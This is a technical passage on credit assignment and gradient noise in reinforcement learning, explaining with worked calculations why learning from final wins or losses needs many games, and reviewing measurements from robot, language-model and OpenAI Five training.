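Some people doubt that results alone could ever be enough to teach good decisions. Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, argued that learning to act is harder in principle than learning to predict. A weather program's forecast can later be compared with the actual weather, which shows the direction in which the forecast should have been different. When a program makes a move, the only feedback is what followed from that move. This doesn't show which moves mattered or what would have happened after a different one, so it doesn't show what the program should change.

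Demski's solution was a model, meaning a way to predict consequences. With such a model, a company can trace falling profits to poor sales, the sales to a faulty product, and the fault to one part of the production line. It can also recognize that a recession is not the staff's fault. Demski suggested that a learner must first learn to predict, at least enough to estimate how well things are going, and can then use its predictions to improve its actions.

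A commenter objected that REINFORCE learns to act without first learning to make predictions. He wrote that it works reasonably well and that learned predictions only reduce the amount of experience it needs. Sutton (1999) similarly writes that REINFORCE is unbiased without a learned value function but learns much more slowly than methods that use one.

Demski was unconvinced at first. REINFORCE assumes that the rewards in an episode belong to the actions in that episode, and he regarded this as a very simple model that the programmer had built in. An animal's life is not divided into separate games. The commenter then proposed a version without episodes, in which each reward strengthens all earlier actions, with less weight on those further back. Demski initially saw the weights as another crude model, but on reflection he agreed with the objection. The learner will wrongly punish some actions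 for a setback it could not have avoided, but it should wrongly reward the same actions at other times, so these errors should average out. He now thought that the weights express how much the learner cares about distant rewards, and need not be a claim about what caused them.

He later added the point to his essay, but he thought the errors would average out only if the learner got into the same situation repeatedly, a condition related to what mathematicians call *ergodicity*. In real life, that could take longer than the universe will last.

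The reservation matters much less for board games. Every game of Go starts from an empty board and nothing carries over from the last one, so each game is naturally a separate episode. The same position at move 181 doesn't have to come up again either, because Williams's theorem concerns the average over all the games the policy might play, and each new game is a fresh sample from them. A neural network also uses the same parameters in many positions, so training on a fight in one game can affect how it plays a similar fight in another.

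Choosing moves at random resolves Demski's original worry about the moves the program didn't make. The player at the start of this section never finds out how a game she opened with A would have gone if she had opened with B. But she has about 500 other games in which the coin came up B, and on average they differ from the A games only in the opening and its consequences.

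## How many games does it take to tell a good early move from a bad one?

The player who tossed a coin between openings A and B was trying to detect a gap of eight percentage points, and 1,000 games were nearly always enough. Black's extension at move 15 improves the chance of winning by only one point. Detecting a gap one-eighth the size takes 64 times as many games, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games.

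### Two moves in an even game

Suppose a player chooses between two moves by coin toss and wins about half her games with either. She plays n games and compares the two win rates.

1. With a win as 1 and a loss as 0, a single result has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. Each move appears in n/2 games, so its win rate has a variance of 0.25 ÷ (n/2) = 0.5/n.
3. The two win rates come from different games, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, which is 1/n.
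4. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one, is the square root of that variance, or 1/√n.

If the true gap is Δ, the standard error shrinks to the size of the gap after 1/Δ² games, and the better move then has the better record about 84% of the time. After 4/Δ² games, the standard error is half the gap, and this rises to about 98%.

| Gap in win rate | Games for one standard error | Games for two standard errors |
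|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 400 |
| 5 points | 400 | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 points | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

Two standard errors is still a fairly weak requirement. A statistician planning a trial usually wants an 80% chance of passing the standard 5% significance test, which takes about 7.8/Δ² games, or nearly 20,000 for a gap of two percentage points. Fewer games are enough when one side usually wins, because the results vary less. If the player won 90% of her games, the variance of a result would be 0.09, and a two-point gap would equal one standard error after 900 games instead of 2,500.

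Most policies don't divide their choices evenly. If the policy plays a move with probability ε, the move appears in nε games and its alternative in the other n(1 − ε). The variance of the difference is then 0.25/(nε) + 0.25/(n(1 − ε)), and the gap equals one standard error after

n = 1 / (4ε(1 − ε)Δ²) games.

For a gap of two points, this is about 6,900 games if the policy plays the move 10% of the time and about 63,000 if it plays it 1% of the time. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rare move, which appears in only about 630 of those 63,000 games.

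REINFORCE needs the same number of games, although it never compares win rates. With one parameter for the choice and the average result as a baseline, each game pushes the parameter by ε(1 − ε)Δ on average, with a standard deviation of about half the square root of ε(1 − ε). The learner takes small steps from the first game, but the average total push towards the better move becomes as large as its standard deviation only after the number of games n given above.

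In *The Variance of Thought*, Yingru Li (2025) distinguishes between the number of games needed to find a good move and the number needed to measure its advantage. A policy that plays a move in 1% of games will try it once every 100 games on average, so finding it takes far fewer games than measuring a two-point gap. Li also proves that a move's advantage cannot exceed the probability that the policy plays something else. If the policy plays a move 99% of the time, that move's advantage is at most one point, because the average it is compared with consists almost entirely of its own results. The policy can play a move with a 50-point advantage at most half the time. The largest improvements are therefore among the moves that the policy does not usually play, and those moves take the most games to measure.

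### A match that ends 51–49

The robotics researcher Eric Jang rebuilt AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, he gave an example of how little a learner gets from final results. In his example, two equally strong policies, A and B, play 100 games of 300 moves each, and A wins 51. A won one game because it happened to make an unusually good move, and it played as usual in the other 99. A learner that imitates the winners then has one useful move to learn from among about 30,000.

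In reality, the learner would not even know that there was a lesson. It sees only the score. The standard error of a win rate over 100 even games is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five points, so A finished one-fifth of a standard error above 50%. Two identical policies would produce a score at least this uneven in 92% of matches, because only an exact tie is closer. The score is practically no evidence that A is better. If A really did win 51% of its games against B, it would take 2,500 games for its lead to reach one standard error and 10,000 to reach two. (These numbers are a quarter of those in the table for a one-point gap, because A's win rate has to differ only from a known 50%, not from a second measured rate.)

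Jang thought that millions of samples could teach a policy something if the learner found a way to mask out the moves that made no difference. The number of games needed depends on the move. If A plays the good move in one game in 100 and it raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point, the difference in win rate will equal one standard error after about a million games. If the move turns an even game into a certain win, a few hundred games are enough. The masking isn't strictly necessary, because errors in crediting ordinary moves cancel on average, although they still add noise.

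The moves in a game should not be counted as separate samples, because they all share one result. A made about 15,000 moves in the match, 150 per game, and 51% of them were in games that it won. If those moves were independent samples, the standard error would be 0.4 points and A's one-point lead would look convincing. But if B blunders and loses a game, that one piece of luck counts in favour of all 150 moves that A made in it. Counting moves is like asking ten members of each of 100 families whether the family owns a car, and then treating the answers as 1,000 separate facts.

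A longer game therefore provides no extra evidence about the extension at move 15, because Black makes that choice once per game and sees one result. A learner can evaluate a recurring kind of choice from fewer games. Suppose a single parameter governs how readily Black attacks, and 20 opportunities to attack arise in each game. If Black chooses at random each time, and each attack adds the same small amount to the chance of winning, then each game contains 20 separate trials of attacking. The learner needs only a twentieth as many games to find out whether attacking helps as it would with one opportunity per game.

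### How much of a result depends on one decision

The effect of the extension is hard to see because so much else affects the result. Yingru Li calculates how much of the variation in results comes from each decision. At the start of an even game, Black has a 50% chance of winning. Each move raises or lowers the chance a little, and at the end it is either 0% or 100%. These changes are uncorrelated, because before each move the expected change is zero, so the variances that they contribute simply add up to the variance of the result. A choice between two moves, with probabilities ε and 1 − ε and a gap of Δ, contributes

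ε(1 − ε)Δ².

The opponent's moves and any dice rolls add variation in the same way. Li's main results are for tasks that have neither, such as working through a math problem, where all the variation comes from the learner's own choices.

The expert's gambit is an example of this sum. The expert wins 66% of games with the gambit, so the variance of the result is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. The expert finds the follow-up 90% of the time, and it raises the chance of winning from 30% to 70%, so this decision contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.0144. Afterwards, the chance of winning is 70% if the expert found the follow-up and 30% if not. The remaining variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both cases, which brings the total to 0.2244. The follow-up is worth 40 percentage points but accounts for only 6% of the variance, because the expert rarely misses it and the result is still uncertain afterwards.

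*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training robots, proves a closely related identity. It treats the chance of success as a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. If the chance is P at some point in the episode, the expected squares of all later changes add up to P(1 − P). In a game, the total variance from the remaining decisions is therefore 0.25 when a player has a 50% chance of winning, but only 0.09 at 90%.

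In an even game with a small gap between moves, the number of games needed for the gap to equal one standard error is the total variance, 0.25, divided by the decision's contribution to it. A decision that accounts for 1% of the variance therefore takes about 100 games. If all T moves in a game contributed equally, each would take about T games, or about 250 in a 250-move game. For a coin toss between two moves, the gap would then be 1/√T, which is 6.3 percentage points in a 250-move game.

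This result is far more encouraging than Newell's doubts would suggest, because doubling the length of a game only doubles the number of games needed to tell a good move from a bad one. It also means that the effects of the moves in an even game cannot all be too small to measure, since together they account for all the variance in the final result.

In real games, some decisions account for much more of the variance than others. Black's extension contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.01² = 0.000024, about one part in 10,400 of the variance, so it takes about 10,400 games for the extension's effect to equal one standard error. If Black misreads the fight at move 181 half the time, and misreading it lowers the chance of winning from 70% to 30%, that decision accounts for 16% of the variance and takes only about six games. Li calls such decisions *critical forks*. A learner will correct mistakes at these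 forks long before it detects a subtle improvement in the opening.

The calculation also assumes that the choice comes up in every game. If a certain kind of fight occurs in only one game in 50, the learner needs 50 times as many games.

If a win is scored as 1 and a loss as 0, the result has a variance of at most 0.25, whether the game lasts nine moves or 300. The total reward in a task that also gives rewards along the way has no such limit. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues studied what happens when unrelated rewards come between a decision and its payoff in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018). Their program had to find a coloured square in a simulated maze, spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and then pick out the matching square for a reward. The apples had nothing to do with the square, but they counted towards the total reward used to evaluate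 the program's search.

When the apples were worth nothing, the program learned the task despite the delay, as long as it gave distant rewards nearly full weight. It learned more slowly when the apples were worth one point each and their number varied. When the researchers kept the average apple reward the same but made it vary more, performance collapsed. To explain this, Hung and colleagues derived how the variance of the apple rewards affects the signal-to-noise ratio, which they defined as the squared length of the average update divided by the variance of the updates. When the apple rewards vary a lot, this ratio is inversely proportional to their variance. Averaging over more independent episodes raises the ratio in proportion to their number, so a program can make up for ten times the variance with about ten times as many episodes.

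*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by an informal argument. In a task where each step is independent of the others, a longer horizon affects learning only by adding variance to the advantage estimates.

### When every later choice has to be right

The number of games needed grows much faster if one mistake guarantees failure. Li considers a chain of two-way choices in which a player earns a reward of 1 for getting every choice right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the player makes each choice correctly with probability p. After a correct choice with m choices still to come, the chance of success is P = p^m. The average over both options is pP, because a wrong choice never succeeds. The correct choice's advantage is therefore P − pP = (1 − p)P.

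To measure this advantage, the learner makes the correct choice, plays on to the end, and records success or failure. Each such continuation is a *rollout*. Its result has a variance of P(1 − P), so the advantage equals one standard error after

n = (1 − P) / ((1 − p)²P) rollouts.

The table shows the numbers for a player who gets each choice right 90% of the time.

| Choices still to come | Chance of getting them all right | Rollouts per success | Rollouts for one standard error |
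|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 8 | 720 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 19,300 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37,600 | 3.8 million |

Going from 50 moves to 100 doubled the number of games needed when the variance was spread evenly, but here it multiplies the number of rollouts by nearly 200. Replaying from the choice itself does not avoid this increase, as Li points out, because every replay still has to get through all the later choices.

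In the last column, Li compares the correct choice with the policy's average, and the policy already makes that choice 90% of the time. The two success rates differ by only a tenth, so the learner needs about 100 successes to tell them apart, which is roughly what the rollouts in each row contain. Comparing the correct choice with a wrong one takes only about a hundredth as many rollouts, because no episode succeeds after a wrong choice, so even one success is good evidence for the correct one. But this smaller number also grows by a factor of nearly 200 between 50 and 100 choices.

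The problem is the low success rate, not the length itself. A player who got each choice right 99% of the time would make 100 correct choices in a row in 37% of attempts.

*LongRLVR* (2026) finds the same effect in a task that is not a chain. A language model has to pick out several passages from a long text to answer a question, and it gets a reward only for the final answer. The average push towards picking any one of the necessary passages gets weaker as the model becomes less likely to pick the others, because finding that one then rarely changes the result.

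Go is closer to the even spread than to the chain, because a player can recover from most mistakes and the opponent makes mistakes too. In self-play, the win rate stays near 50% however long the game is. A long calculation is closer to the chain, because a single wrong sign makes the answer wrong.

### Does a longer game make each update noisier?

These formulas treat each decision separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every move. Each move has a score, which is the direction of change in the parameters that makes the move more likely. REINFORCE adds up the scores of all the moves in a game and multiplies the sum by the game's result. A longer game adds more terms to the sum, which makes the update noisier.

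In the interview, Jang said that the variance grows with the square of the length, and that treating each word of a language model's answer as a separate action produces more variance than treating the whole answer as a single action. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) corrects the second claim. With only a final reward, the two calculations are identical, because the same result multiplies every score. With rewards along the way, the word-by-word version has less variance, because it can leave out rewards that came before a given word.

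Jang kept the quadratic growth as a worst case. The variance of a sum of T terms is the sum of their T variances plus twice the sum of their T(T − 1)/2 covariances. If the terms all tend to err in the same direction, every covariance is positive and the variance of the sum can grow with T².

This worst case cannot occur if the final result is between 0 and 1 and the individual scores have a maximum size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) proves in four steps that, under these conditions, the variance grows at most in proportion to the length.

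1. The score of each move averages zero, whatever happened earlier in the game.
2. By the time the player makes a later move, the score of an earlier one is a fixed number. Multiplying a fixed number by something that averages zero gives a product that also averages zero.
3. When we square the sum of the scores, the products of different scores therefore disappear on average, and only the squares remain. If no squared score exceeds G², the average square of the sum is at most T × G².
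4. Multiplying by a result between 0 and 1 cannot make a square larger, so the variance of the update is also at most T × G².

For example, suppose one parameter governs 100 decisions about whether to attack, each with a probability of 50%. Each score is +0.5 or −0.5. Because the player chooses at random each time, the scores mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 5 in either direction, with an average square of 25. With 400 decisions, the typical sum is 10 and the average square is 100, so making the game four times as long quadruples the variance.

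Some of Jang's covariances may still be positive, because the same result multiplies both scores, but their total cannot push the variance above the limit. *TIC-GRPO* (2025) gives a separate proof of the identity in the third step. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already described the growth as nearly linear. It proposed changing the parameters at random once per episode instead of choosing each action at random, which makes this source of noise independent of the episode's length.

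The proof would fail if the total reward could grow with the length of the episode, as it does when a program adds up a reward for every step. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that the variance of REINFORCE then grows as a power of the horizon. For discounted rewards, leaving out the rewards that came before each action makes the variance independent of the horizon, but a game with only a final result has no earlier rewards to leave out.

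The number of games needed depends on the variance divided by the square of the average update, so linear growth in variance does not guarantee linear growth in the number of games. If the average update stays the same size as games get longer, the number of games needed grows at most in proportion to their length, which agrees with the even spread. In Li's chain, however, the average update shrinks exponentially, and faster than the noise does.

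*To Critic Or Not To Critic* concludes that a program should vary the number of episodes in each update with the horizon. Dividing the update by episode length is no substitute when all the episodes have the same length, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

### At most one bit per game

Newell doubted that a win, a loss or a draw held enough information to learn from. The argument returned in 2025, because companies were training language models on long tasks with a single pass-or-fail reward. If a learner succeeds with probability p, the average information in its result is

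H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The formula gives one bit when p is 50%, about 0.47 bits at 10%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits, but the other 99 results in 100 are failures that provide about 0.014 bits each. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used this formula in an essay to explain why self-play works so well. An opponent of equal strength keeps the win rate near 50%, where each game can provide the most information.

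When the success rate is low, it also takes more episodes to detect that one move is better than another. Suppose that two moves are equally frequent and one makes success a tenth more likely than the other. If the better move raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, the gap between the two rates equals one standard error after about 400 episodes, but if it raises the rate from 1% to 1.1%, that takes about 42,000 episodes.

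*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows why a policy gradient can't get more than this from a game. The update is the sum of the scores multiplied by a single number, which is the result minus any baseline. The program can calculate the scores from its own policy and moves, so only that number depends on the reward. The update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than the number does, even if it changes billions of parameters. A policy that never succeeds gets the same number every time, so it learns nothing.

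The company also tested a consequence of the argument, that a model with little information to learn should need few trainable parameters. It trained a language model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, so the results could provide at most about 320,000 bits. The researchers froze the original network of eight billion parameters and trained an add-on with about three million. Training the add-on achieved the same peak performance as training the whole network. This agrees with the limit, but it does not show that the model learned close to one bit per attempt, because the improvement may have needed very little capacity.

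The philosopher Toby Ord compared this limit with ordinary language-model training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and then receives the right answer. Ord estimated that each token provides about three bits of information for most of this training. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass or a fail gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, and for the longest tasks he estimated less than one bit per million tokens.

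Ord cautioned that these numbers are upper limits, and a learner may fall well short of either one. Awarding partial marks for a task would raise the limit, though he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment is worth very little.

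*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on that last point to offer an explanation that its author calls speculative. Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, although the results behind them contain very few bits. The author suggests that these bits are all about the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text is unrelated to it. He points out that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than a policy gradient, although imitation provides a signal at every token. But he agrees that the limit matters when there is a lot to learn, because a few bits can adjust a model that already succeeds fairly often but cannot teach a model language from scratch.

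He describes all the bits as signal, which overstates how much they help to judge one particular move. Suppose a learner knows that one of two moves wins 51% of games and the other 49%, but not which is which. A game provides up to one bit about who won, but only 1 − H(0.51), or about 0.0003 bits, about which move is better. At that rate, the learner would need about 3,500 games to get one bit of evidence about which move is better. The rest of the information in each result concerns the other decisions and luck.

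This also helps answer the sceptic's objection from the first section, which compared the one bit in a game's result with the more than 900 bits needed to tell Black what to play in that game. The learner can add up small amounts of evidence over millions of games, so it doesn't have to get all the instruction for a game from that game's result. By Thinking Machines' count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, went through about 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most about 5.3 million bits from their results.

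The one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients. Thinking Machines suggests that a program could learn much more from each episode if it also learned to predict what it observes. For example, a Go program that tries to predict White's replies can learn from each one, even when it could have predicted the game's result.

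## How accurate are the update directions used in real training?

The last section counted games for one decision at a time, but each training update changes all of a neural network's parameters at once, and there can be millions of them. An update therefore has a direction in a space with one dimension per parameter. With enough computing power, researchers can check how close that direction is to the policy gradient, the direction that raises the average result fastest.

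The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is calculated by multiplying the two updates together parameter by parameter, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the updates' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a small step of fixed length, the improvement in the average result is proportional to the cosine, so a step with a cosine of 0.1 gains a tenth as much as one with a cosine of 1. That is still much better than chance, since two random directions in a network with a million parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.001, positive or negative.

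### The gradient noise scale

A program usually averages the updates from many episodes, called a *batch*, before it changes its parameters. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the noise with a single number, the *gradient noise scale*:

ℬ = (the variance of the update from one example, summed over all parameters) ÷ (the squared length of the true gradient).

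With one parameter, ℬ is the number of games after which the average push equals one standard error. This number was about 10,400 for Black's extension at move 15. With many parameters, ℬ also gives the approximate cosine for a batch of B examples.

1. Averaging over a batch leaves the average update equal to the true gradient, G, and divides the variance by B. The squared length of the error is therefore ℬ/B times the squared length of G, on average.
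2. In a space with very many dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to G. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is about |G|² × (1 + ℬ/B).
3. The cosine is the length of G divided by the length of the estimate, or about 1/√(1 + ℬ/B).

| Batch size | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| ℬ/10,000 | 0.01 |
| ℬ/100 | 0.10 |
| ℬ/10 | 0.30 |
| ℬ | 0.71 |
| 10ℬ | 0.95 |

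McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to be larger in tasks with rare rewards or long horizons. They also used it to predict the largest useful batch size, and were right to within about a factor of ten. These sizes ranged from about 20 for a simple image task to more than ten million for the video game Dota 2.

### Measurements on simulated robots

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the cosine for simulated robots learning to move with PPO and TRPO, two popular policy-gradient methods that limit how far one update can change the policy. Standard programs used about 2,000 state-action pairs for each update, where a pair is one situation and the robot's action in it. At several points in training, the researchers estimated the true gradient from ten million pairs and compared it with ten estimates from smaller samples.

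With 2,000 pairs, the estimates were poor, and their correlation with the reference was sometimes zero or negative. Yet the robots kept improving, and they were still far from the maximum reward. The estimates became less accurate as training went on and were worse for a humanoid robot than for simpler ones.

If the cosine is 0.1 with 2,000 pairs, the noise scale is about 200,000 pairs. Ten million pairs would then give a cosine of 0.99, which is accurate enough to use as a reference. But pairs from the same episode are not independent. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 2,000 pairs come from only two episodes.

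These tasks reward the robot at every step, for example for moving forward, so the experiment doesn't test how noisy policy gradients are when the only feedback is a single win or loss.

Small gains in accuracy still mattered. With 2,000 pairs, a learned baseline made the estimates agree only slightly better, but programs trained without a baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward as those trained with one.

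Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the program with the most accurate gradients does not always learn best. They trained simulated robots with PPO and varied whether the policy controlled each joint's torque, target speed or target position. When a robot arm had to reach a target, the versions that learned better had less accurate gradients. In a walking task, the better version had less accurate gradients for the first 700,000 steps and more accurate ones after that.

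One possible reason is that the gradient becomes harder to estimate as the policy improves. Near the best policy, the true gradient is short, so the same amount of noise changes its estimated direction more. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated this effect exactly for some simple control systems. The noise-to-signal ratio typically rose as the policy approached an optimum, in some cases so steeply that it could make the policy collapse.

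Schneider and colleagues also tested accuracy more directly by training the robot arm on batches of 100,000 samples instead of the usual 64, which made the gradients more accurate. The arm learned in fewer updates and reached a better final policy with speed or position control, but it still learned poorly with torque control. Each update also took about 1,560 times as much data. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) cites 2008 experiments by Roberts and Tedrake in which the signal-to-noise ratio did track learning when all the methods had the same budget.

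More accurate update directions also led to better results in *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (Che, Dong and Namkoong, 2024). The paper's program schedules jobs in simulated queues and uses the simulator's inner workings to calculate how a slight change in each decision would have changed the total cost. Its gradient from a single simulated run was more accurate than REINFORCE's gradient from 1,000 runs in 94.5% of 10,800 settings. In one scheduling task, it also led to lower costs than REINFORCE achieved with 1,000 times as much data. Much of REINFORCE's noise in these tasks thus comes from not using information about how each decision affected the cost.

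### Measurements on language models

Estimating a reference gradient for a language model takes a lot of compute because every episode is a long answer. But the length of the updates gives indirect evidence of their accuracy. If an update is mostly noise, its length is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. Once the update is mostly signal, its length hardly changes with larger batches, and the slope is near 0.

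*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a slope of −0.471 for a language model trained with PPO on batches of 256 to 2,048. The updates were therefore mostly noise, even with the largest batch. That slope suggests a noise scale of about 14,000 by the formula above, with cosines of about 0.14 for the smallest batch and 0.36 for the largest. This estimate is rough because a slope of −0.49 would triple the noise scale.

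In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements of a language model's gradients are repeatable. They estimated a gradient for each of a set of math problems and scored each problem by the cosine between its gradient and the average gradient for a separate set of competition problems. Then they repeated the measurement with new answers from the model and calculated the correlation between the old and new scores.

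| Answers per problem | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.49 |
| 512 | 0.79 |

These correlations measure whether a problem that scores highly once will do so again, not the cosine between an update and the true gradient. With 32 answers per problem, the scores are mostly noise, and many programs train on fewer. *Structure Over Scale* (2026), for example, used eight answers per problem in its main experiments.

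Noisy scores can still be useful. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the rewards for half of the training problems with coin tosses, so the model could learn nothing from them. They trained the model on the highest-scoring quarter of the problems. Only 18% of the selected problems had coin-toss rewards at the start of training, although this rose to 30% by step 100. The model averaged 44% on the test problems, compared with 37% for a model trained on a random selection.

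### Why learning survives poor updates

A program makes many updates, so their errors can cancel. If each batch is a hundredth of the noise scale, each update has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient. Over 100 updates, with steps so small that the true gradient hardly changes, the useful parts all point the same way and add up to 100 times the length of one. The errors are independent, so they add up to only about ten times the length of one. The total change therefore has a cosine of 0.71, the same as one update from a batch 100 times as large. Accuracy thus depends on the number of episodes over which the true gradient stays roughly the same, which may be far more than one batch.

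The steps must be small because noise moves the parameters sideways. The gain from a step is proportional to its length, but the harm from this sideways movement grows with the square of the length. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that, compared with a perfect gradient, noise divides both the best step size and the expected improvement by 1 + ℬ/B.

With a batch of ℬ/100, each update achieves 1/101 of the improvement from a perfect one, so 100 updates achieve about 99% of that improvement. A single update using all the same episodes would achieve only 50%. Small, inaccurate updates can therefore make better use of the episodes than a single accurate one. But they take longer, because the program has to make them one after another, whereas many computers can play the games for a large batch at once.

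A step more than twice the best size can make the policy worse on average. This may explain why the policy in *Structure Over Scale* collapsed immediately with a constant step size and batches of 64. A step size that rose briefly and then decayed prevented the collapse. Other researchers had reported that constant step sizes were stable with large batches.

A program can also learn an important decision reliably even if the cosine of the whole update is low. Suppose a policy has 1,000 parameters, and each controls one choice between two moves, which the player makes by coin toss in every game. One choice is how to read the fight in the corner, and the player wins 70% of games after reading it correctly and 30% after misreading it. The other 999 choices make no difference. With a baseline of 0.5, each game pushes every parameter up or down by 0.25. The push on the fight's parameter is in the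 right direction in 70% of games, so it averages 0.1. The noise scale is therefore about

1,000 × 0.25² ÷ 0.1² = 6,250 games.

The update from a batch of 100 games has a cosine of only about 0.13 with the true gradient, but it will almost always push the fight's parameter in the right direction. The other parameters drift at random, which does no harm because the choices they control don't matter.

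### What averaging does not explain

The calculation assumes that the true gradient stays the same while the errors cancel. But the gradient changes as the policy changes, and in self-play it also changes with the opponent. If the errors take 10,000 updates to cancel, the first of those updates may be out of date by the time the last one is made. Nobody has shown that the gradients in the robot experiments stayed the same for long enough.

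Averaging also cannot remove bias, because a larger batch only brings an update closer to the method's own average direction, even if that direction is wrong. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* separates bias from noise in robot control tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate the true gradient. It compares PPO, which uses a learned value estimate (a critic), with GRPO, which instead compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts. In one task, PPO had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons, but from update 500 to update 5,000 its average direction was always further from the true gradient than GRPO's.

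PPO maximizes a substitute for the reward, which it calculates from recent episodes. Ilyas and colleagues found that later in training, steps that improved this substitute often lowered the real reward. For PPO, this continued even with several orders of magnitude more data. They concluded that existing theory could not explain why the robots kept improving.

An average over many tasks can also hide differences between them. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) points out that one update may suit some of a language model's problems but not others, and that a step size safe for some may be too large for others. This conflict would remain even if the average gradient were perfectly accurate.

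### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five shows what very large batches can achieve in a very long game. The AI company OpenAI trained the program, mostly through games against itself, to play Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the training.

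A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program chooses an action every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game. It learned with PPO from batches of up to 2,949,120 time steps, as many as in about 147 games. Each batch consisted of 184,320 snippets of 16 steps (about two seconds of play). Most snippets ended long before the game did, so the program used generalised advantage estimation, which relies partly on the program's own estimates of what would follow.

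Even these batches may have been smaller than the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues measured a noise scale of at least ten million for an early version of the five-player game. If both papers count steps the same way, the largest batch had a cosine of at most about 0.48.

The program made up for this with many updates. Rerun, a second training run, used batches of only 983,040 steps, about 49 games' worth. But it went through about 56,000 versions of the policy with 32 updates each, for a total of nearly 90 million games' worth of play. It won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

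Berner and colleagues also tested batch size in smaller experiments on early training. A batch eight times as large reached the same skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates, so it needed about three times as much play. By McCandlish and colleagues' formula, this suggests a noise scale of about 270,000 steps, far below ten million. The estimate is probably lower partly because the noise scale grows during training, and larger batches did help more at higher skill levels. Berner and colleagues also did not adjust the step size for each batch size, which may have made the larger batches less effective.

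Large batches did not make up for old data. At first, the program played whole games before it learned from them, so some of the data was several hours old. Updates from data that old were often useless or destructive. Even a delay of about eight versions, or a few minutes, slowed learning significantly.

Another experiment tested whether the program learned better when distant rewards counted for more. Like Karpathy's Pong code, OpenAI Five's training discounted distant rewards. Most of the experiments used a horizon of 180 seconds, meaning that a reward 180 seconds away counted 37% as much as an immediate one. Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled version of the program with different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins, up to the longest they tried, which were 6 to 12 minutes. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 decisions, so the program could learn from consequences thousands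 of decisions later. But it was already skilled, and it was not learning from wins and losses alone.

OpenAI Five also received rewards for gaining gold and experience, destroying towers and many other events, and penalties for events such as a hero's death. Berner and colleagues say that these extra rewards were important for successful training. They were especially important for early decisions, because with the 180-second setting, a win 45 minutes later has less than a millionth of its full weight. The final version used 840 seconds, which still gives a win only about 4% of its full weight at the start of a 45-minute game. OpenAI Five's victory is therefore weak evidence that final results alone can teach good openings.

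A small experiment by Berner and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained a version with rewards only for winning and losing, and discounted future rewards on a one-hour timescale, so that a win 45 minutes away kept nearly half its weight. It reached a skill rating of 155. A random player is rated 0 on this scale, and a player rated 8.3 points above another wins about 80% of their games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners was rated about 100, and the version that beat the world champions had a rating of 254. The version trained only on results became much better than the hand-written program, but it needed far more play than a version with the extra rewards. After watching its games, the researchers thought it had learned to coordinate fights near the end but played less effectively at the beginning.

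## How can a program learn from fewer games?

REINFORCE needs many games because it scores every move by the final result, and most of the variation in that result comes from other moves. A program can learn from fewer games if it replaces the result with a number that depends less on the rest of the game. The number can come from a learned estimate, a search through possible continuations, or a model of which moves lead to which rewards. Learned estimates and models can be wrong, which adds bias, and searching takes computation.

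### Judging a move by the next position

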